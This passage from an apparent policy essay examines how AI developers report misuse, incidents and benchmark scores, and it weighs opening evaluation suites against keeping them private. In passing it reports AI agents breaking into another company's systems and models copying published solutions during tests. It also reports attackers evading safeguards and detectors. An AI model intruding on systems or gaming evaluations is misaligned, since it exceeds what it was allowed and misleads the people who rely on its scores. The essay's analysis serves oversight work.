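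A law that required AI developers to publish BBQ scores would probably have similar problems unless it also specified the prompts and the treatment of refusals, and required the counts behind each score. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format, which would also help with model reports.

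A BBQ score does worst on two of the five tests, tracking real unfairness and resisting faking, because a developer can train a model on the published questions until it reliably answers "unknown". Error counts for each group on a realistic task would reveal much more if someone other than the developer chose the task and could check the missing data.

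## Reporting usage, misuse and incidents after release

Even a good test includes only the situations its designers thought of. Once the invented hospital model is in use, nurses will paste in half-finished prescriptions, ask about drugs the test never covered and act on some of the wrong answers. Only records of actual use can show how often this happens and who gets hurt. They can also reveal tactics that no test of a model's refusals would uncover. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that hackers ran attacks with Claude using access keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers.

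### What developers can count

| Measure | Who records it | Usual unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and kinds of use | Developer | Users per week or month; share of messages on each topic | Use through other companies' products; purposes that users hide |
| Policy enforcement | Developer | Accounts banned; appeals; bans reversed | Violations nobody detects; people who return with new accounts |
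| Misuse cases | Developer's investigators, sometimes after a tip | Operations, accounts or victims | Cases nobody notices; misuse of downloaded models |
| Security incidents | Developer, its customers or a regulator | Events that meet a set definition | Events just outside the definition |
| User complaints | Developer or a regulator | Complaints received | Harm that users don't notice or don't report |
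| Bug-bounty findings | Developer or the platform that runs the program | Accepted reports; payments | Flaws outside the program's scope; flaws that finders keep or sell |

Complaint counts depend heavily on how easy it is to complain. Suppose the hospital model gives 1,000 wrong doses in a month, and nurses notice 100 of them and report 10. A more prominent "report a problem" button might raise the reports to 50 without any change in the model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires regular public reports on user notices, complaints and automated moderation, as OpenAI explains in its filing. But Anthropic files these reports only for the features of Claude.ai that fall within the law's scope.

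In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. The number of accepted reports depends on how much the company pays and which flaws qualify, so a rise may reflect only a bigger budget. A payment also doesn't show that criminals never learned of the flaw. Anthropic describes a hacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the hacker had broken into and extorted.

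### How reported misuse can triple while misuse stays the same

Suppose people misuse a model in 1,000 sessions every month. The developer detects 20% of them and reports 200 cases. The next month it installs better detection software, detects 60% and reports 600 cases, three times as many, although the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

If every reported case is real, the number reported is

sessions × misuse rate × detection rate

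so tripling any one of the three has the same effect on the total:

| | Sessions | Misuse cases | Share detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 million | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| More use | 30 million | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |
| More misuse per session | 10 million | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |

A reader who sees only the last column can't tell whether the model has become more dangerous. Including the number of sessions as a denominator would show whether use had grown. The report also needs to define what counts as a violation, because a developer that starts counting a new kind will report more cases even if nobody behaves differently.

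The developer should also describe how it detects misuse and say whether anyone confirmed the cases. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions would produce about 10,000 false alarms a month, far more than the 600 real cases. Readers also need to know which traffic the detector covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access. A misuse count based on those classifiers would have missed any misuse in those 133 million exchanges.

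The number of missed cases is the hardest figure to estimate. One way is to have testers imitate misuse in 100 sessions without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 60, the detection rate is about 60%, give or take 10 points, and 600 reported cases would mean about 860 to 1,200 in total. The true number could be higher, because criminals may hide better than testers.

Tips from outside provide another estimate of the detection rate. Suppose other companies send the developer leads on 50 cases, and it had already caught 30 of them. If the tips are independent of its own methods, this also suggests a detection rate of 60%. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with such a tip, from WhatsApp. A developer that published how many cases others reported to it, and how many of those it had already caught, would give readers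 a rough idea of how much it misses.

### Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports how many accounts it banned in each half-year, how many users appealed and how many bans it reversed. It published these figures in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and, most recently, July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals ÷ appeals |
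|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last half-year, but Anthropic doesn't explain why on the page. It also doesn't give the total number of accounts or the reasons for the bans, which can include breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. The definition seems to have widened since August 2025, when Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy as grounds for a ban. But the January 2026 edition already used the wider wording, so that change can't explain the latest jump. Possible causes include a wave of automated sign-ups, better detection or stricter enforcement of a rule.

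The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic either made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the bans were mistakes. The real figure is probably much lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

Anthropic's child-safety figures are easier to interpret because the company divides them by detection method. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from software that compares uploads with known illegal material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. If a better classifier raises the next total, readers will be able to tell. But they can't compare this total with the previous one, which counted pieces of content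 (5,005) instead of reports.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the same six months, about eight times Anthropic's total, but doesn't give a total for banned accounts. OpenAI has more users, and its detection may differ. OpenAI's explanation of its 2025 figures noted that it may file several reports about the same user or image, so the total isn't a count of offenders.

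### What Anthropic's threat report shows

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are therefore good evidence of what people can do with Claude, but not of how often they do it.

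Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. Security teams can learn from this case that blocking a known piece of malware may work only briefly. Anthropic also lists technical traces of several operations, such as web addresses, which other companies can search for in their own records.

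The report also shows how much a count depends on its unit. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 fabricated news stories for a political party's supporters. A Turkish company used one Claude account to build a platform that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, mainly to influence politics in Malaysia. Each case counts as one operation, but the Bangladeshi case is 29 times as large when measured in Claude accounts, even though the Turkish company's operation was arguably more ambitious.

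Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread. It put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because the campaign used several platforms but didn't reach genuine communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although Anthropic also found no evidence that this content had reached a wider audience. The ratings seem inconsistent, so comparisons between them may be unreliable, especially when the ratings come from different companies.

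Anthropic's biggest omission is an estimate of how much misuse it failed to detect. Stolen keys make detection harder because the activity appears to come from the keys' rightful owners, and one hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on such keys. The only misuse Anthropic found of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models was one case of distillation. The models' safeguards may have worked, but criminals may also have had little time to try the models, since Anthropic published its card for Fable only in June.

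A report can give a clear total of banned accounts without showing how many were banned for each reason. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In a separate study, it analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Either cyber misuse led to a tiny fraction of all bans, or the study covered only some of the accounts banned for it. A breakdown of bans by reason would show which is true.

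OpenAI's threat reports have similar gaps. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, but doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI banned. One group blamed AI data centers for high electricity prices, and the other criticized US technology policy and had links to accounts attacking OpenAI itself. Most posts got little or no attention. OpenAI had an obvious interest in publicizing campaigns against its own industry, which is a reason to ask how it chose which ones to report, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

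### What OpenAI's usage data shows

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, is closer to a statistical survey. It shows what people discuss with ChatGPT, how much of their use is for work, and how use varies by age and region. It covers only personal accounts and excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

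OpenAI explains in its documentation for the first version of the data that it sampled 100,000 messages a month from users who gave their age as 18 or over. A language model sorted each message into categories, and no researcher read the text. OpenAI also published the sorting prompts, so outsiders can judge the category definitions. The data are much better documented than any of the misuse counts.

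The sample is large enough to measure common uses precisely. If 1% of messages concern a topic, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.06 percentage points. But in the example above, only one session in 10,000 was misuse. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would contain about 10 such cases, and could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance.

Misuse isn't one of the seven broad topics, so a scammer's love letter would count as "Writing". A nurse's question about a dose could fall under "Technical help", which includes mathematical calculation, or "Practical Guidance", which includes fitness and beauty. The data can show that a use is common enough to deserve a safety test, but not whether the answers were right or what happened to the patient.

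### Incident reports to California

Under SB 53, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services through a secure portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a report must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The office or the attorney general may share reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't obtain them, and according to CalMatters (2025), even lawmakers may receive versions that omit information companies call trade secrets.

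The office's page gives no incident counts, and its first annual report isn't due until 2027. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the office must withhold information on much the same grounds that let developers redact their own documents. The number of reports received should still be safe to publish.

That number will be easy to misread because the law defines an incident so narrowly. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says that was a mistake. The state could therefore report very few incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. The 15-day deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to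 report. The annual report would be more useful if it also gave the number of reports that fell outside the definition and the number that came from the public.

### Privacy, attackers and the penalty for looking

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything they know about misuse. Case studies can expose individuals, who may be innocent. Anthropic's report, for instance, describes two suspected hackers as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and names the company where one of them had interned.

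Aggregated reporting avoids most of this problem, since a total such as 11.4 million bans identifies nobody. For finer breakdowns of usage data, OpenAI uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one message can affect the published figures. With OpenAI's setting (ε = 2), including or removing one message changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee applies to single messages, so someone who sends thousands has less protection. Aggregation also removes detail that readers may need. If California reported 12 incidents without naming the developers, readers couldn't tell whether one company was responsible for all 12.

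Disclosure can also help attackers avoid detection. The Russian group rebuilt its malware automatically, which shows how quickly a published technical trace could lose its value. The risk of evasion is a strong reason to keep detection rules secret, but a weaker reason to withhold overall detection rates. An attacker who learns that a developer catches 60% of attempts also learns that five independent attempts have only a 1% chance of all going unnoticed (0.4⁵). Rates for each kind of misuse are riskier to publish because they would point attackers to the weakest defenses, but developers could give them to regulators confidentially.

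The hardest objection to answer is that publishing counts punishes the companies that search most thoroughly for misuse. If two developers each have 1,000 cases of misuse, the one that detects 60% will report 600 and the one that detects 20% will report 200. If customers and journalists conclude that the second is safer, the first has a reason to search less. Keeping all counts secret would remove that incentive but leave the public without any figures. Requiring every developer to measure what share of misuse it detects and publish an estimated total seems better, because both companies would report about 1,000. Regulators could also treat a developer's failure to measure its detection rate as a worse sign than a high count.

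Records of how people use a model track real harm more directly than any benchmark in a system card. But raw counts of misuse are a poor way to tell which models are safer, because a low count may only mean weak detection. A developer can lower its count by looking less or defining misuse more narrowly, and outsiders can rarely check. Counts would reveal much more if an independent party tested how well each company detects misuse and every company used the same definition.

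## Arguments for and against opening evaluation suites

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's misuse counts or most of its test scores. A developer could let them check the scores by opening all or part of its evaluation suite to the public. Most objections to opening a suite are strong reasons to withhold the questions but much weaker reasons to withhold the rest.

### Finding faulty questions and graders

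Outsiders can find mistakes that a test's makers missed. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 of its questions and invited people to report errors. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, ran a bug bounty for serious errors until March 2025. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, later judged about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

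In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the whole public exam with subject experts and several AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain, noting what kind of expert could settle each one. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. On questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points.

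The figure of 1,143 includes ambiguous wording and formatting errors as well as wrong answers. The gain in scores may also be too large. The reviewers used models' answers to help spot suspicious questions, which makes an error easier to catch when the models disagree with the answer key than when they share its mistake. Corrections found this way tend to raise scores. Zhai and colleagues all work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but they also used outside experts and published the corrected questions with a record of the faults, so others can check the work.

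Graders can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and a model's code must pass a set of automated tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. A model could fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function another name.

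OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16% of the benchmark. If they were impossible to solve, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults quickly. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, yet OpenAI didn't report many of the faults for 18 months. It then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built by Scale AI, but withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

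OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The top pass rate had reached 80.3%, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must have been both broken and passed. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

A developer auditing its own tests in private would have less reason to look for mistakes that inflate its model's scores, and anyone else relying on those scores would have to trust that it had looked.

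### Reusing tests and comparing results

Opening a suite also saves others from building their own. A small company with a medical chatbot, or a regulator with no pharmacists on staff, could run the 500 dosing questions on a new model without writing any of them.

Reuse can also improve the shared software. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a public harness from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers noticed that the harness's default limit of 256 tokens cut some models off before they finished reasoning, and raised it to 1,000. If the harness had been private, outsiders might have seen only the low scores.

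Shared suites would also make results easier to compare, especially if developers recorded them in the same format. Ghosh and colleagues drew much of their data from Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation records that can import results from several widely used harnesses. A common format can't recover settings that nobody recorded, so it is most useful when developers publish the harness's full output.

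Mistakes in a shared test affect everyone who uses it. A comparison on identical questions is also unfair if only one of the models has seen them. For this reason, the 2026 paper on Humanity's Last Exam by Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety and their contributors, titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, separately lists models released after the questions became public. GPT-4o, released before then, scored 2.7%, and GPT-5, released after, scored 25.3%. Most of that gap is probably real progress, but scores on the public questions can't prove it, so the organizers also keep a private set.

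### How much leaked questions raise scores

GSM8K, a set of school math problems, has been public since 2021. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tried to measure how much public access had inflated models' scores. They had people write a matching test, GSM1k, without help from language models. Its 1,205 problems were new, so no model could have trained on them.

The researchers also checked that the new problems weren't harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

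Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families usually did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. A three-point gap could easily be chance for a single model that gets about 80% right, so a pattern across a family is better evidence than one model's result. The models that dropped had not merely memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

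A later experiment, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), controlled the leak directly by training small models on data that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more from the same number. Additional training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so 100 copies is a poor guide to how many would matter for today's leading models.

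Contamination was OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. In one case, Gemini gave the task description and the exact fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, along with the software version that might have introduced it.

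OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, but it doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. The evidence doesn't show that any company cheated, because the tasks come from popular public projects that developers commonly use as training data.

The problem has continued since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have only been pretrained, can reproduce complete questions and reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for these leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

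If the hospital model got no credit for the 100 dosing questions that also appeared in its training data, its score would fall from 86% to 66%. This correction is severe, because a model that has memorized an answer may also be able to work it out. Excluding those questions gives 83%, which is probably closer to the model's real ability.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that leaked questions also become less useful for telling models apart. If every model has memorized the same 100 dosing questions, only the other 400 can show which model is better. Of those, the questions that are still difficult will be the most informative.

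### Accidental leaks and deliberate training

Test questions can enter training data by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, such as web crawlers that copy a benchmark's files or a blog post that works through its questions. Developers may also use collections of practice questions that happen to include similar ones. Some developers deliberately train on test questions to climb a leaderboard.

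Developers can also tune a model to a test without training it on the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some may collect training problems that resemble a benchmark, or release the checkpoint that scores highest on it. One of the models whose scores dropped most from GSM8K to GSM1k showed little sign of having memorized GSM8K. The Llemma models' training data, which is public, contained a few GSM8K problems, but the models gained little or nothing from them. Across all the models, those that seemed to have memorized more of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was far from perfect.

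Accidental and deliberate training on test material need different remedies. OpenAI recommends that test makers password-protect the files they post, and that developers filter out any page with a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the page as test material. These steps help prevent accidents, but a developer that wants a higher score can ignore them.

Keeping the questions secret is a stronger defense. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, does this but still publishes a leaderboard and sample questions. A determined developer could use the samples to write thousands of similar questions. Models that can search the web or a project's files may also find published answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions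 this way.

Contamination is a good reason to withhold questions and answers, but not the number of questions, the reply limit, the number of tries or the failure rate, because a model can't raise its score by memorizing any of these.

Only some graders would reveal answers if published. A rule that accepts any dose within 1% of the correct one doesn't reveal the correct dose. But the tests that grade a programming task may reveal part of the solution, as the test that checks for "get_annotation" does. A developer could describe such a grader and publish its error rate without releasing its code.

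### Dangerous questions and revealing results

Arithmetic questions are easy to replace if they leak, but a leaked biology question could help someone build a weapon. To test whether a model can fix a failed laboratory procedure, the test's makers have to describe the procedure and write down the solution. Hundreds of such answers, checked by experts, could serve as a manual or as training data for another model.

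Cybersecurity tests vary more in how risky they are to publish. A task based on a flaw that software makers have already fixed may be safe to release, but one based on an unknown flaw in widely used software would give attackers a new target.

Test makers can leave out the most dangerous material, but the test then reveals less about the danger. Humanity's Last Exam banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and its makers removed sensitive information before releasing it. A model could do well on these questions without being able to guide someone through an attack, and a private test can come closer to measuring that ability.

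The danger justifies withholding the questions, the answers and any jailbreak prompts that draw out the answers, but not the number of questions, who wrote them, how experts scored or how often the model refused. The developer can usually also report how often two experts agreed on the marks without publishing the scoring guide.

In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) warn that disclosing safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) helps well-meaning people choose a protected model but also helps offenders find a vulnerable one. If a report showed that one image generator blocked 99% of abusive requests and another blocked 60%, both parents and offenders could use that information. Unlike most of the other objections, this one applies to publishing failure rates.

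The most direct test for child safety also cannot be published. CSAM is illegal in most countries, and the United States prohibits generating it intentionally, even to test a model, so there is no standard set of test material. Some developers test with harmless stand-ins, and others avoid this kind of testing altogether.

Very little is currently public. Kale and colleagues looked for model cards or system cards for 14 popular image and video generators and found them for nine. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models reported an evaluation for CSAM. The other developers may have safeguards that they don't describe, but parents and regulators can't tell from the cards.

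The worry about helping offenders seems most serious for models that people can download, because a company can't recall copies that people already have. If it runs a model only on its own servers, it can fix a weakness before publishing the failure rate. But Kale and colleagues note that most AI-generated abuse material already comes from open-source models, and that offenders work together to get around safeguards. Offenders would probably learn less from an overall failure rate than the public would. The exact requests that defeated the safeguards would be much more useful to them, so developers should keep those private.

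Kale and colleagues still want lawmakers to require developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM out of their training data, and to let approved institutions test models securely.

### Cost and commercial secrecy

Good questions are expensive to write. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, and also needed experts to review the submissions. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 for GSM1k. If publication shortens a test's useful life from three years to one, a developer has to pay for three tests over three years instead of one.

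Keeping tests private saves less than this suggests, because models eventually become too good for private tests too. Outsiders may also do work on a public test that its owner would otherwise have to pay for. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks, for a total of more than 800 reviews.

One compromise is to publish the questions once they have lost most of their value. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it.

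Developers may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A test might contain customers' documents or the company's own code, or reveal the company's next product. An outside organization may own the test and forbid publication. These are good reasons to withhold questions and stored replies, and sometimes a grader that the company has spent heavily to develop.

Commercial concerns are weak reasons to hide basic facts about the test. A rival would learn almost nothing useful from a statement such as "500 questions, one try each, exact matching, 14% wrong". The developer may fear that the 14% error rate will put off customers, but customers have reason to want a figure that could change their decision.

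### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute release

OpenAI has been fairly open with tests of ordinary professional skills. It published all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and in 2025 it released 220 of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations. OpenAI now wants more tests to be written privately because published questions can end up in training data.

OpenAI's audits show how much a developer can disclose about a test's quality even when it can't publish every question. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI reported that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks and that five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in a separate review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision. A developer could publish the same kind of information about a secret biology test.

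Anthropic has shared testing software more readily than questions about weapons. In October 2025 it released Petri, which uses one model to probe another in invented scenarios and a third to judge the results. Anthropic argued that no single organization could find every way AI systems might fail. Publishing the scenarios carries some risk, since later models could learn to recognize them. Anthropic has kept some of its biological-weapons tests private, including the 33 questions mentioned in its Claude 4 report, which is reasonable because the content is dangerous.

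The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes a similar distinction. Since 2024 it has given away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Ghosh and colleagues can import Inspect results into their collection. But the institute said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its testing methods confidential, because revealing them could allow manipulation.

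That is a convincing reason to hide the questions and the exact scenarios. It is a less convincing reason to hide methods in general, because readers need to know how hard the testers tried to interpret a low score on a dangerous skill. The institute has less reason than a developer to make a model look good, but its tests could still contain mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam, and outsiders would be unlikely to find them.

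## Ways to check results without publishing the test

A developer or test maker can keep its questions secret and still let outsiders check the results. The ways to do this differ in who sees the questions, who holds the model's weights and whom readers have to trust.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who holds the weights | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test run by a third party | Its makers, and the developer if it keeps the prompts | Developer | The test's makers; the developer to delete the prompts |
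| Public sample, hidden remainder | Everyone sees the sample | Developer | The same parties, though anyone can check the sample |
| Secure reading room | The test's owner and approved reviewers | Developer | The reviewers; the developer to show complete records |
| Published commitment | The developer, until it reveals the plan | Developer | Whoever keeps the dated record |
| Secure hardware | Evaluator only | Developer only | The chip maker, the cloud company and whoever checked the code |
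| Proof of a score | Developer and auditor | Developer only | Whoever chose the questions |

### Secret, partly public and rotating tests

Suppose an association of pharmacists writes 500 new dosing questions and doesn't publish them. It sends them to the hospital model through the developer's ordinary programming interface, grades the replies and publishes the score. The association never sees the weights, but the questions pass through the developer's servers, where a logging system could save them for training. Readers have to trust that the developer deletes the questions and that the association wrote good ones.

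The association could publish 50 of the questions, chosen at random. Other pharmacists could then judge whether the questions resemble real work. Even if they found no faults, up to about 6% of the other 450 could still be faulty, by the rule of three. The published questions would also help detect cheating, because a model that scores 95% on them and 80% on the hidden ones has probably seen the published ones.

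Replacing the questions every year limits the damage from a leak but makes scores harder to compare between years. If the best score rises from 80% to 85%, the new questions may be easier. The association would have to run an older model on the new questions to find out.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. When Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024, no model it tested could solve more than 2% of the problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

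The public didn't know then that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it only before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rivals scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was funding the work.

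In the discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Outsiders can't easily check such an agreement, and a company that kept to it could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but couldn't vouch for it until the held-out problems were ready.

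Epoch AI's test of o3 in April 2025 produced a lower score than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools, more computing power, or a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290), so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

The held-out problems have since allowed a more direct check. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give separate results for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for the rest. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

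| Model and tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, and neither GPT-5.4 Pro gap is statistically significant. These results are some evidence against gross cheating, but they don't rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 percentage points, so a real 10-point advantage could easily go unnoticed. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier. Publishing the same split for other companies' models, which had no access to either part, would help separate differences in difficulty from the effect of access. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI also had the wording of the held-out problems and lacked only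 the solutions, which it could have paid mathematicians to work out.

Secrecy also seems to have let errors survive, because only 12 FrontierMath problems are public and few outsiders could have found the errors sooner. The 2024 announcement estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version released that June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models.

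Epoch AI's newer tests need less secrecy because they use unsolved problems, whose answers can't leak until someone solves them. Epoch AI has also changed who owns the tests, and it alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone can buy the programs that check the answers, though at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes another set, of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, including solutions to many of the 68 problems, and later models may learn from them.

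### ARC Prize's hidden sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, has stricter rules about its funders. AI companies donate to it, but it discloses all its donors and gives them no access to the hidden puzzles. It divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. The "semi-private" set is for testing commercial models, whose developers must agree not to retain the puzzles. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its own competition.

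ARC Prize acknowledges that the semi-private puzzles may leak over time, because it has to send them to the companies' servers. It releases a new version of the test about once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. A narrowing gap could mean models have started to overfit the hidden puzzles too.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its hidden puzzles on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because its no-retention rule conflicted with Anthropic's policy, which allowed the company to keep all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse. Anthropic later introduced a system that it says gives business customers the same privacy as no retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

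A score can be hard to interpret even when the puzzles are hidden. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on the same semi-private set, 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. The runs cost $26,000 and $19,000, although ARC Prize's published policy caps each run at $10,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic may also have trained Claude Opus 5 for the test's style, since it developed the model after the format became public. On a private test of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5.

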